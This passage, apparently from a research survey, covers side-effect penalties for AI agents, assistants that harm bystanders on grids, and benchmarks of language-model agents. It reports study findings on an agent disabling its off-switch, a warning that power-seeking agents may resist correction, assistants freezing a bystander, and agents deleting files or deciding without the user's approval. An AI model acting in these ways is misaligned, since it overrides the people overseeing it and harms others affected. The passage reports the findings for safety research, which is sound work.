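Equal probabilities are also not entirely neutral, because they depend on how the designer divides up the possibilities. In an example from *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023), one option is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while another is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the options average 5 and 4. If the designer splits the second state into two identical copies, the averages become 4 and 5, so the second option now ranks higher. An agent could likewise give door A extra weight only because its map records more details near A.

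Krakovna and colleagues compared their future-task bonus with a simpler one for being able to return to the starting state. In one level, a box blocked the agent's way, and pushing it in any direction made the original arrangement impossible to restore. The agent with the simpler bonus would lose it whichever way it pushed, so it took the shortest route and permanently jammed the box in a corner. The future-task agent pushed the box sideways, where it could still be moved. This agent caused no side effects in any level small enough for exact calculation. When a neural network replaced the exact calculation, it caused 0.22 side effects per attempt in the box level and 1.04 in the hardest level, compared with 1 and 3 for an agent without the bonus.

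*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, penalises changes in the agent's abilities instead of rewarding the abilities themselves. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals that it never has to pursue and define its reward as

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

R is the reward for the actual task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The extra goals can be random. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner, probably because a jammed crate makes many different goals harder to achieve.

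The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects its designers to switch it off could increase its abilities by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In the off-switch test, the version that counted only losses disabled the switch, while full AUP left it alone.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. AUP helped with just one extra goal, which the agent learned from random exploration. In the task with the most random change, AUP had 39% of an ordinary agent's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. In another task it prevented only about a quarter of the side effects, and with a large enough penalty the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable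 Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) chooses λ by raising it after each harmful action and lowering it after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target.

### The incentive to interfere

An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible may try to stop people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who will eat it. Once the sushi is gone, no future task can involve it. The agent therefore went out of its way to take the dish off the belt. An agent that maximised its own empowerment would have the same incentive.

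They define an interference incentive by imagining that the agent has no task and receives only the bonus. If it could then do better than by following a baseline, such as doing nothing, it has an incentive to interfere. To remove this incentive, they compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed the baseline from the start. For each future task, the bonus uses the number of steps needed by the slower of the two:

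γ^max(N(i), N′(i))

where N′(i) is the number for the copy. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the copy can never complete a task that needs it, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that doing nothing then earns at least as much bonus as any other behaviour, provided that nothing in the environment is random. In the sushi level, the baseline cut interference from every attempt to none with exact calculation, and from 0.64 to 0.05 per attempt with the neural network.

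Researchers disagree about what an agent's actions should be compared with. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Turner and colleagues found that comparing with the starting state instead made the agent stop a pallet that was on its way to a person, because the pallet's movement counted as a change. When the comparison was with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken in that world.

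Krakovna and colleagues reply with an example in which AUP's comparison fails. An agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open carries no further penalty. A comparison with the start of the task would give the agent a reason to close the door.

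The cart robot would face a similar choice if its measure included the colleague's options. Suppose it has parked in front of B when the colleague turns round and heads there. The robot has a reason to move the cart if it compares the outcome with the start, when B was free, but not if it compares it with doing nothing from that moment, because leaving the cart there then counts as having no effect. This is a strong argument for comparing with the start when an agent may have acted too early on a wrong belief.

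### When the agent learns the goal later

AUP and the future-task bonus seem sensible, but their designers had not derived them from a precise statement of the problem. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, supply one in the form of a game. An agent starts with probabilities over what its designer might want. At some later time t, the designer tells it the true goal, and from then on it pursues that goal as well as possible. Until then it can learn nothing more about the goal. The theorem states that the expected value of the agent's behaviour before time t is

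(1 − γ) × E[Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)]

where the sum runs from step 0 to step t. R̄ is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. POWER(sₜ) is how well the agent could do from state sₜ, again averaged over the possible rewards. The best behaviour therefore balances doing well by its current estimate against staying able to pursue whatever the goal turns out to be.

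If the designer has the same chance q of revealing the goal at every step, the agent can treat each state s as worth

(1 − q) × R̄(s) + q × V̄(s)

where V̄(s) is the average value of the best plan from s for each possible goal. The agent should care more about keeping options open when it expects to hear soon. If it will never hear, it can do no better than maximise R̄.

By the same reasoning, waiting has value for the cart robot, which the 1% rule leaves out. Suppose the robot can hold the cart until the colleague reaches a door, losing 0.4 units by doing so. It then parks in front of B if B is free to block, and otherwise loses 1 more unit, so its average loss from waiting is 0.4 + P(B). This is less than the average loss from parking now whenever P(B) is between about 0.4% and 60%.

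Waiting can even protect a colleague whose goal is missing from the robot's list. If the colleague is heading for C and the robot gives A and B 50% each, it waits, sees the colleague go through C, and parks in front of B. But an overconfident robot that gives B a probability of 0.3% parks in front of B at once, so it gains nothing from the option to wait.

Turner and colleagues used the game to score AUP in two gridworlds, revealing a goal after ten steps. AUP did better than an ordinary agent for 78% of 1,000 random goals in a level where the agent could jam a crate in a corner, but for only 49% in a level where it could bump into a person. They don't know why it did worse there. When the revealed goal penalised bumping into the person, AUP did much better than the ordinary agent. Few random goals depend on leaving people alone, so a random goal may be a poor stand-in for what a person cares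 about.

They also warn that an agent that maximises its own POWER may resist correction, or go so far away that its designers can't easily reach it.

### Whose options does the agent protect?

In all these methods, the agent preserves what it could do itself. Turner and colleagues say that they neither assume nor model another agent in SafeLife. This suits their purpose of letting a designer correct the agent's goal later, but it protects a bystander less well. The cart robot can roll the cart away from B in a few steps, so parking there hardly affects its own abilities. If the colleague cannot move the cart, they cannot use the door at all.

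Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this objection in a simulated kitchen, where one agent cooks and another uses the kitchen afterwards. They compared their expected-value reward with a version of the future-task method that has no baseline and assumes the next cook has the same abilities as the first. The table shows each cook's extra steps, with negative numbers for steps saved.

| Situation | No added reward: first cook, next cook | Own abilities: first cook, next cook | Other's abilities: first cook, next cook |
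|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge left open spoils the food | 0, cannot cook | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Next cook has a peanut allergy | 0, cannot cook | 1, cannot cook | 2, 0 |
| Next cook is shorter | 0, cannot cook | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

Considering only its own abilities was enough for a cook when both cooks needed the same things, but not when the cooks differed. The tall cook put the salt on the top shelf, which it could easily reach. After cooking with peanuts, the cook that considered only its own abilities cleaned the kitchen, which takes one step, but a person with an allergy needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two.

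These results favour modelling other people, but the considerate cook knew exactly who was coming next and what they could do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that if the probabilities are inaccurate, their reward may lead an agent to ignore people's needs or actively harm them. If the considerate cook had given the allergy a probability of zero, it would have cleaned the kitchen once and left.

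## A bystander frozen by someone else's assistant

The considerate cook gave weight to the next person in the kitchen, even though it could be wrong about their needs. An assistant that learns to help one user often gives no weight to anyone else. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how such an assistant affects a bystander on a small grid. Its 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, is the paper with the calendar assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms.

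The Disempower-Grid test suite contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal, and neither reward depends on the other. Both follow a standard route-planning algorithm. The assistant learns by trial and error over 1.25 million steps, in episodes of 50 steps. Its ordinary objectives give it no reward for anything that happens to the bystander.

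The program that generates the layouts starts the user in a spot with few exits and puts boxes next to the user, so the user needs help. It keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and rejects any layout in which the bystander cannot reach their goal, so the bystander needs nothing from the assistant at the start.

### When an assistant counts as disempowering

Disempower-Grid estimates a person's empowerment by trying each of their possible next actions, letting everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and recording where the person ends up. A person who ends up in the same place whatever they do has an empowerment of zero.

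An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment with it than with an assistant that acts at random. In symbols, the loss is

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's expected empowerment, added up over the episode. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero.

The paper's theorem gives a condition under which this must happen. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with what the random assistant would do, it raises the user's future empowerment by at least δ₁ and lowers the bystander's by at least δ₂. Let η be how many more trade-off actions the trained assistant takes than the random one, and let ε be the most that its other behaviour could benefit the bystander. Then

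D ≥ η × δ₂ − ε

so the bystander loses whenever η × δ₂ is greater than ε. For example, if the assistant takes five extra trade-off actions, each costing the bystander at least 0.8 bits, and its other behaviour gives back at most 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 3 bits over the episode.

The theorem is little more than the losses minus the gains, and it cannot be used to predict how often an assistant will learn such actions. But δ₁, the user's gain, does not appear in the bound, so the bystander can lose a great deal even when the user gains almost nothing.

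The paper's main example is closing a bottleneck. Closing a hallway with a box is a trade-off action if it helps the user but leaves the bystander fewer places to reach.

### Four levels of capability

The study gave assistants four levels of capability. The table shows what each assistant could do and what happened in a hand-designed example.

| Assistant | What it can do | Result for the bystander |
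|---|---|---|
| Push only | Walks around and pushes boxes next to it | Loses about as much as with the push-and-pull assistant, although the user gains less |
| Push and pull | Also pulls boxes | Cannot leave a hallway, because the assistant has pushed a box into it |
| Move any box | Has no body and slides any box to a free neighbouring square | Loses empowerment, although the assistant cannot stand in anyone's way |
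| Move and freeze | Also stops the bystander from moving for four steps | Spends more time frozen as the assistant's training goes on |

An assistant can harm a bystander by closing a passage, putting a box on top of the bystander's goal, or freezing the bystander. It can also do harm by failing to act. The push-and-pull assistant could have reopened the hallway but left the box where it was, because nothing in its objective rewarded it for going back.

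The assistant also didn't need to close the hallway, since the user would have gained just as much if it had stepped aside without pushing the box. Limiting the assistant to pushing reduced the benefit to the user more than the harm to the bystander, which is a reason not to rely on weaker assistants for safety. The push-only assistant also could not undo a bad push.

The assistant learned to freeze the bystander even though its objective contained only the user's empowerment, a measure of the user's control over their surroundings. Suppose the user can step left or right, and a wandering bystander is equally likely to be standing on either square. Half of the user's attempts to move fail, so their empowerment is 0.5 bits. If the assistant freezes the bystander somewhere else, every attempt succeeds and the user's empowerment rises to 1 bit, so the objective rewards freezing the bystander.

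### Ninety-six layouts in a hundred

The revised study used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each level of capability. It trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach a particular goal, an objective based on goal inference. Depending on capability and objective, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts.

The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander. The assistant using goal inference disempowered the bystander in 96% of these layouts, and the one with the empowerment objective did so in 27%. With 100 layouts, the standard errors are about two and four points, so the difference is too large to attribute to chance. In at least 69 layouts, the bystander lost empowerment under goal inference but not under the empowerment objective.

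This changes the lesson of the first version, which presented the harm as a weakness of goal-free assistance. An assistant with a specific goal can be much worse for a bystander than a goal-free one, and each objective serves only one person.

The paper's hypothesis is that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movement as noise that interferes with the user's progress. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the wandering bystander in the example above was also noise to an assistant that maximised empowerment. The two assistants may also differ because a frozen bystander is an obstacle, which is a loss to an assistant that counts all the places the user could go, but matters to an assistant that considers only one route only if the bystander is blocking it. Recording where bystanders stood when the assistant froze them would help to test this.

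Using a random assistant as the standard also affects the figures, because a random assistant sometimes freezes the bystander too. Suppose it has ten actions, one of which freezes the bystander for four steps, and that each new freeze restarts the count. The bystander would then be unable to move for about a third of the episode, and a trained assistant that froze them for a fifth of it could still count as harmless. This standard makes 27% look better than a comparison with no assistant would, and it makes rates at different levels of capability hard to compare. It doesn't explain the contrast between 96% and 27%, since the same standard applied to both objectives.

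### Adding the bystander to the objective

The most direct remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues took the idea from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020). In that paper, agents that valued empowerment as well as their task earned higher average rewards, but they were cooperating, so they had less reason to take options from one another.

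The trial used 110 versions of the push-and-pull grid, which differed in where the key and the goals were. A person had to pick up the key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the versions. In the other four, a goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there.

In 52% of those 106 layouts, an assistant trained on joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment (p < 0.001). In the remaining 48%, it had no significant effect (p = 0.10). Across all 106 layouts, the bystander's reward was higher and the user's reward was lower than with the assistant that ignored the bystander (p < 0.001 for both).

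The researchers had expected joint empowerment to fail, but it protected the bystander well. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, an earlier conference abstract by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), had reported that such extensions let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The trial supports this for the bystander, but the user lost some of the assistant's help, though not all of it, since in at least one layout the user was still better off than with a random assistant.

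A smaller weight on the bystander might harm the user less. The trial tested this weight, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the caring coefficient, only at 0 and 1. When stepping aside helps the user just as much as blocking the hallway, any weight above zero is enough to keep the hallway open, much as a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make an agent return a key. A larger weight is needed only when the two people's interests really conflict.

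A plain sum also lets a large gain for one person outweigh the complete loss of another's options. Heitzig and Potham propose a total that resists this:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

where the sum runs over all the people affected, power is their measure of how well a person could attain their possible goals, and ξ sets how strongly the total protects those with the least. Suppose an assistant can give the user 3 bits of power and leave the bystander with 0, or give each of them 1 bit. The plain sum is 3 in one case and 2 in the other, so it favours freezing the bystander. With ξ = 1, P is −0.17 for the unequal split and 0 for the equal one. At that setting, no gain for the user could make up for reducing the bystander from 1 bit to 0.

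They also suggest letting an assistant pursue some other objective only if people's total long-term power does not fall, but warn that sometimes no available action may satisfy such a constraint.

Every method of this kind needs some knowledge of the bystander. To compute joint empowerment, an assistant has to know what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowded building. Heitzig and Potham's total also needs a model of each bystander's behaviour.

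### A frozen person reveals no goal

Freezing someone also removes the evidence about what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between a person's goal and the events that follow, and prove that it can never exceed the person's empowerment. A bystander with two equally likely goals has 1 bit to reveal. While they are frozen, their empowerment is zero, so an observer learns nothing about which goal they have, and the probability of each stays at 50%.

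A bystander stuck behind a box can reveal more about their goal by walking up to the closed hallway, because an observer can then infer that they wanted to go through it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that someone can reveal a goal in this way without attaining it.

An assistant is more likely to harm a frozen bystander if it forgets why they are standing still. Suppose it assumes that people who have reached their goal stand still 90% of the time, and that people who want to be elsewhere stand still 10% of the time. Four motionless steps multiply the odds that the bystander has arrived by 9⁴, or 6,561. An assistant that started at 1% would now be 98.5% sure that the bystander is where they want to be, and would conclude that closing the hallway does no harm. Because the bystander could not move, those four steps should not count as evidence, just as an assistant's own waiting should not.

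### Indifference or a wrong belief?

In Disempower-Grid, an assistant that maximises the user's chance of reaching their goal observes that goal, so the harm to the bystander doesn't require a wrong belief about the user. It doesn't require any belief about the bystander's goal either, because the assistant's objective gives that goal no weight. The 96% figure therefore doesn't measure overconfidence about bystanders.

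The cart robot blocks door B when the probability it assigns to the colleague wanting B is below α₁/(100 × α₂). As α₂, the weight on the colleague, approaches zero, this threshold grows without limit, and once it passes 100% the robot blocks B even if it is certain that the colleague wants to go there. Better calibration, tempering or a longer list of goals would not change this, because they help only an agent that already gives the bystander some weight.

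The study is therefore good evidence that committing to one person's goal can harm a bystander, but it does not show how much harm comes from being wrong about what the bystander wants.

An experiment on the same grids could measure this by comparing four assistants:

| Assistant | Weight on the bystander | Belief about the bystander's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Zero | None needed |
| Informed | Equal to the user's | Knows the true goal |
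| Inferring | Equal to the user's | Posterior over a list that includes the true goal |
| Misspecified | Equal to the user's | Posterior over a list that lacks the true goal |

The gap between the indifferent and informed assistants would measure the harm from giving the bystander no weight. If the inferring assistant did more harm than the informed one, the cause would be ordinary uncertainty or a wrong likelihood. Any further harm from the misspecified assistant would come from its incomplete list of goals. Suppose the bystander fails to reach their goal in 60% of layouts with the indifferent assistant, 5% with the informed one, 10% with the inferring one and 30% with the misspecified one. The missing goal would then account for the 20-percentage-point difference between the last two, and 100 layouts per assistant would be enough to detect it.

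The researchers would also need to record the assistant's posterior just before it moves each box. They could then check whether the goals it gave a probability below 1% were true less than 1% of the time. They could also run every assistant with and without the ability to pull boxes to measure how much of the damage comes from acts the assistant cannot undo.

The outcome measure should be whether the bystander reaches their goal. If a bystander can reach 24 squares and the assistant covers the one that was their goal, they can no longer reach it, but their empowerment falls by only 0.06 bits when measured over a long enough horizon.

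*MindZero* (2026) already contains part of this design. A helper on a grid watches a person who wants to assemble two blocks of particular colours, infers the pair step by step, and receives a large penalty if it commits to the wrong pair too early. But the helper is inferring the goal of the person it is helping. The proposed experiment would apply the same test to someone the assistant has no instruction to help.

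### Small grids and patient bystanders

The existing results come from five-by-five grids, with empowerment measured over three steps. This measure can miss lasting harm and exaggerate a short delay. From a corner, a person can reach at most ten of the 25 squares in three steps, and the opposite corner is eight steps away, so an assistant could permanently cut the bystander off from a distant goal without immediately lowering their measured empowerment. A four-step freeze reduces it to zero at once, although it delays the bystander by less than a tenth of the episode.

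The bystanders also never learn from what the assistant does, and they cannot ask it to stop. A real colleague might move the box or complain, which would reduce the harm. They might also stop using the hallway, which would hide the harm from anyone who looked only at where people walked.

The 27% and 96% figures are also not estimates of how often assistants harm bystanders in practice, because every generated layout starts with the user hemmed in by boxes. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment in their example grids requires a bottleneck. Offices and hospitals have many narrow corridors and scarce rooms, but nobody has counted how often an assistant has a reason to close one.

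Evidence from real use is scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how AI assistants can disempower the people who use them, leaves harm to other users for future work. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) provides closer evidence from a simulated shop, where language-model agents changed the wrong customer's account when a search returned that customer first. Showing the agents every matching customer made this less common.

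## Language-model agents that settle early on one reading of a request

The assistants in the grid experiments had their objectives written into their reward, but an agent built on a language model has to work out the user's goal from a written request. It acts by calling tools such as a search engine, a calendar or a file system. It usually keeps no explicit set of possible goals or posterior over them, so one reading can shape every later step without the agent ever assigning it a probability.

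Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this settling inside the model. They gave an agent the same question ten times, with some randomness in its output, and compared the runs partway through. At each step, a language model represents what it has read and written so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In their main model, Llama-3.1-70B, the list has 8,192 entries. Mehta and Datta measured how similar these lists were across runs:

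similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of run i at a given step, and the cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in exactly the same direction. The paper calls high similarity "representational commitment" and uses "premature commitment" only for early settling that prevents a useful change of course.

The agent answered 100 factual questions by searching for documents. When its hidden states at step 4 were more alike across runs of the same question, the finished runs varied less in length (r = −0.35). The same pattern appeared with two other models and a second set of questions. Three partial runs were enough to predict fairly well which questions would produce variable runs, so a designer could use the measure to decide where more evidence or human review might help.

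Much of the pattern arises because runs that found the same documents had similar hidden states and went on to behave similarly. Overlap in the text they found predicted stability better than hidden states did (r = −0.63), and after accounting for it, hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction. On the harder half of the questions, the association disappeared (r = −0.02).

Stable runs were not necessarily correct. For 62 of the 94 questions in the main analysis, the agent was right in at least 80% of runs. For another 21, it gave the same answer in at least 60% of runs but was right in at most 20%. Hidden-state similarity did not differ significantly between these groups. A designer who trusted the agent whenever its runs agreed would accept a wrong answer to about a quarter of these 83 questions. The true share may be lower, because the grouping seems to rely on strict word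 matching. On the same 100 questions, the agent was right about 70% of the time under the strict rule and 92% under a looser one.

Mehta and Datta also prompted the agent after three steps to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral text of the same length, but not significantly less than with no added text. Its answers did not improve. Mehta and Datta advise against using this prompt generally because it can reinforce a wrong reading.

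The measure cannot show that a commitment was premature. To show that, an experiment would have to give the agent evidence against its first reading and check whether it changed its approach. The questions also had fixed answers, so the study does not measure wrong beliefs about what a person wants.

### Goals that the user left out

Sometimes a request leaves out part of the goal. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, which leads to overdraft fees. The user did not mention the card because they were wrong about what the chatbot would do.

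Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems to test whether language models can recover such hidden goals. The problems come from five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and directing satellites. In each problem, a simulated person wants two to six facts to be true at the end, such as one block being on top of another. The robot's list of goals lacks some of these facts, and the person has false beliefs about the starting situation. The language model is given the person's plan, the true situation, the person's beliefs about it and the robot's list, and has to name everything the person wants.

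The table gives percentages for two models. "After asking" means that the model first put questions to a simulated user.

| Model and domain | Goal facts found | Whole list right | Whole list right after asking | Answers with invented goals | Invented goals after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, Rovers | 88 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Driverlog | 82 | 39 | 31 | 7 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Childsnack | 74 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 51 |
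| Qwen3.5-27B, Blocksworld | 72 | 19 | 27 | 25 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Satellite | 74 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 19 |
| Gemma-4-26B, Rovers | 62 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, Driverlog | 63 | 31 | 32 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemma-4-26B, Childsnack | 71 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma-4-26B, Blocksworld | 65 | 13 | 42 | 19 | 38 |
| Gemma-4-26B, Satellite | 47 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 21 |

In Rovers, Qwen found 88% of the goal facts but got the whole list right in only 52% of cases. In Satellite, Gemma found 47% of the goal facts and got the whole list right in 4% of cases. The 88% and 47% figures overstate how well the models did, because they include goals already on the robot's list. Qwen found 75% of the hidden goals in Rovers, and Gemma found 30% of them in Satellite.

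The models also added goals that the person did not have. A third model, Mistral, invented goals in 82% of its Blocksworld answers, about four in each. Inventing a goal can harm a bystander as much as missing a real one. For example, a calendar assistant that wrongly infers that its user wants a weekly meeting would take a room from someone who needs it.

None of the models asked a question until the researchers told them to. Gemma then asked an average of two questions per case, Qwen four and Mistral six. Asking helped Gemma greatly in Blocksworld but lowered Qwen's score by 8 to 15 percentage points in three domains. Both models also invented goals more often in every domain when they asked questions. Another language model, which knew the true goals, played the user. It sometimes gave false answers, such as saying that the robot's list was complete, and at other times recited the goals.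 The results are therefore weak evidence of how much these models would learn from real people.

### How often an early guess is wrong

Even a very good observer often cannot tell early on what someone wants. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 destinations. One observer applied Bayes' rule, with a prior based on each walker's past visits and a Boltzmann model of their steps. The walkers took nearly the shortest path, which fits this model, so the observer did about as well as the evidence allowed. Its best guess was right 34.8% of the time halfway along the path and 67.7% of the time after 90% of the path. A neural network that Doering and colleagues trained for the task did about equally well at the halfway point, with 36.3%.

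The best guess at the halfway point was therefore wrong about two-thirds of the time, even though the goal set was complete and the likelihood was nearly correct. A language-model agent treats such a guess as certain when it writes down one interpretation and plans from it.

### Acting before the user has decided

An agent can also treat a question as an order. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in simulated jobs, such as managing files or reviewing contracts. For up to four turns, another language model pressed the agent to act. The test has 16 categories of risk with 67 scenarios each. Every scenario ran twice, once with a prompt telling the agent it was trusted to work independently and once with a prompt warning it to stay within its permissions.

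Three of the categories are relevant here. An agent misreads intent if, for example, it treats a request for a draft or a comparison as permission to act, or acts before it is clear what the target is and whether the user has confirmed. It decides without approval if it makes an important decision that a person should make. The third category covers agents that do their task but ignore harmful side effects. The table gives the percentage of runs that one of the judges, the language model Llama-4-Maverick, rated unsafe.

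| Model | Misread intent | Decided without approval | Ignored side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 85.8 | 56.0 | 99.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81.3 | 11.2 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9 | 29.1 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.2 | 4.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.7 | 11.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.3 | 71.6 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.8 | 1.5 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 37.3 | 3.7 | 61.7 |
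| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9 | 1.5 | 68.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.2 |

These rates describe agents under deliberate pressure, so they don't estimate how often agents fail ordinary users. The test also did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The distinction between safe and unsafe runs is also unclear. When Jia and colleagues had people label 160 runs, two people agreed with each other on 80% of them, and individual labels matched those of the main judge, GPT-5.4, 78% of the time.

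The large differences between models are still informative. Across the 12 models, those with fewer unsafe runs generally made progress on more of their tasks (rank correlation −0.85), so the safer models did not get their scores by doing less. In 93 of 170 sampled unsafe runs, the agent took its first unsafe step within its first two turns.

In one of these runs, a user whose shared workspace was almost full asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find old files and suggest a cleanup plan. After the agent compared the candidates, the user told it to remove the batch that took up the most space and not to get stuck on confirming each item, and it deleted the files. Jia and colleagues count this as misread intent because the agent's instructions required confirmation of the exact files, which nobody had given. But the user did ask for a deletion, so the run is weak evidence that the agent misunderstood the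 user and better evidence that it dropped a safeguard for anyone who still needed the files.

Partial confirmation is another pressure in this category. The user approves one item, such as a single file on a list, and the agent treats the whole request as settled. Jia and colleagues count this as unsafe, but they report rates for the category as a whole, not for this mistake.

Users who reveal a request piece by piece can cause a similar failure. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for a simulated user. They kept the versions that made an agent fail most often, while checking that the user still gave the agent what it needed to succeed. They did this for seven agents in four domains, and success rates fell in all 28 combinations, by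 a median of 22.9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on delivery tasks, for example, fell from 64% to 39%.

Adding requests one at a time accounted for 55% of the user behaviours in an analysis of GPT-5.4's failures on delivery, shopping and travel tasks. One recurring weakness was that the agent committed itself before settling all the options and constraints. The search picked out users who cause failures, so the drop with typical users would probably be smaller. When Xie and colleagues had a different language model play the same user in telecom tasks, GPT-5.4's drop shrank from 25 points to less than 5.

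### Can an agent say how sure it is?

If an agent could put a reliable probability on its reading of a request, it could apply a threshold like the cart robot's. Few studies have measured whether language models' probabilities for a user's goal are calibrated. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) comes closest. It tested 41 models on sorting short requests into a fixed list of intents, and used the probability each model gave to the words of its own answer as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.066 for one version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.768 for the worst model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. The measure depends partly on the length of each intent's name.

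*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it states in words is not, or the reverse. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites growing evidence that models' stated confidence is often too high and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. That evidence concerns whether an answer is correct. Stating the right level of confidence about a user's goal may be harder, because a user who asks about cancelling an order may not have decided whether to cancel.

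### What a question costs

Language models often guess what a user means instead of asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Models often pick one interpretation and answer without mentioning the other. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a study in which ten models asked too few questions, a problem that worsened as conversations went on, and another in which agents made up missing details that a tool required.

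*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) used simulated users and ambiguous questions to measure the burden of asking for clarification. The table gives averages per conversation on one of its datasets.

| Strategy | Wrong assumptions | Length of conversation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special strategy | 0.81 | 1.9 turns | 63.5% |
| DisPO, which asks selectively | 0.68 | 2.1 turns | 64.7% |
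| Clarifying questions | 0.28 | 4.2 turns | 59.8% |

The clarifying strategy needed about 4.3 extra turns for each wrong assumption it avoided, and DisPO needed about 1.5. The clarifying strategy is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong assumption is more than about 4.3 times as bad for the user as an extra turn. That may not be true for a trivia question, but it would be true when an agent is about to delete a file that someone needs. The strategy also gave fewer correct answers, perhaps because many of its questions were useless. In an average conversation, it repeated 1.8 questions and asked 0.9 irrelevant ones.

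Designers can limit the number of questions an agent asks. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks and allowed them between one and three questions. The limit reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they had earned with unlimited questions. These averages cover whole tasks, so they do not show whether the agents saved their questions for steps they could not undo.

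An agent that can ask only a few questions has to choose them well. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that acting too early can lead to irreversible mistakes, and proposes that an agent should ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve what it does next. The second condition is essential. Suppose an agent thinks the user is equally likely to want either of two fonts for a report, and is 97% sure that the user no longer needs the old draft it is about to delete. Asking about the font would resolve 1 bit of uncertainty, and asking about the draft only 0.19 bits. But if deleting a needed draft means a loss of 100 units, the 3% risk is an expected loss of 3 units, while a wrong font takes only a moment to change, so the agent should ask about the draft.

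### When somebody else needed the file

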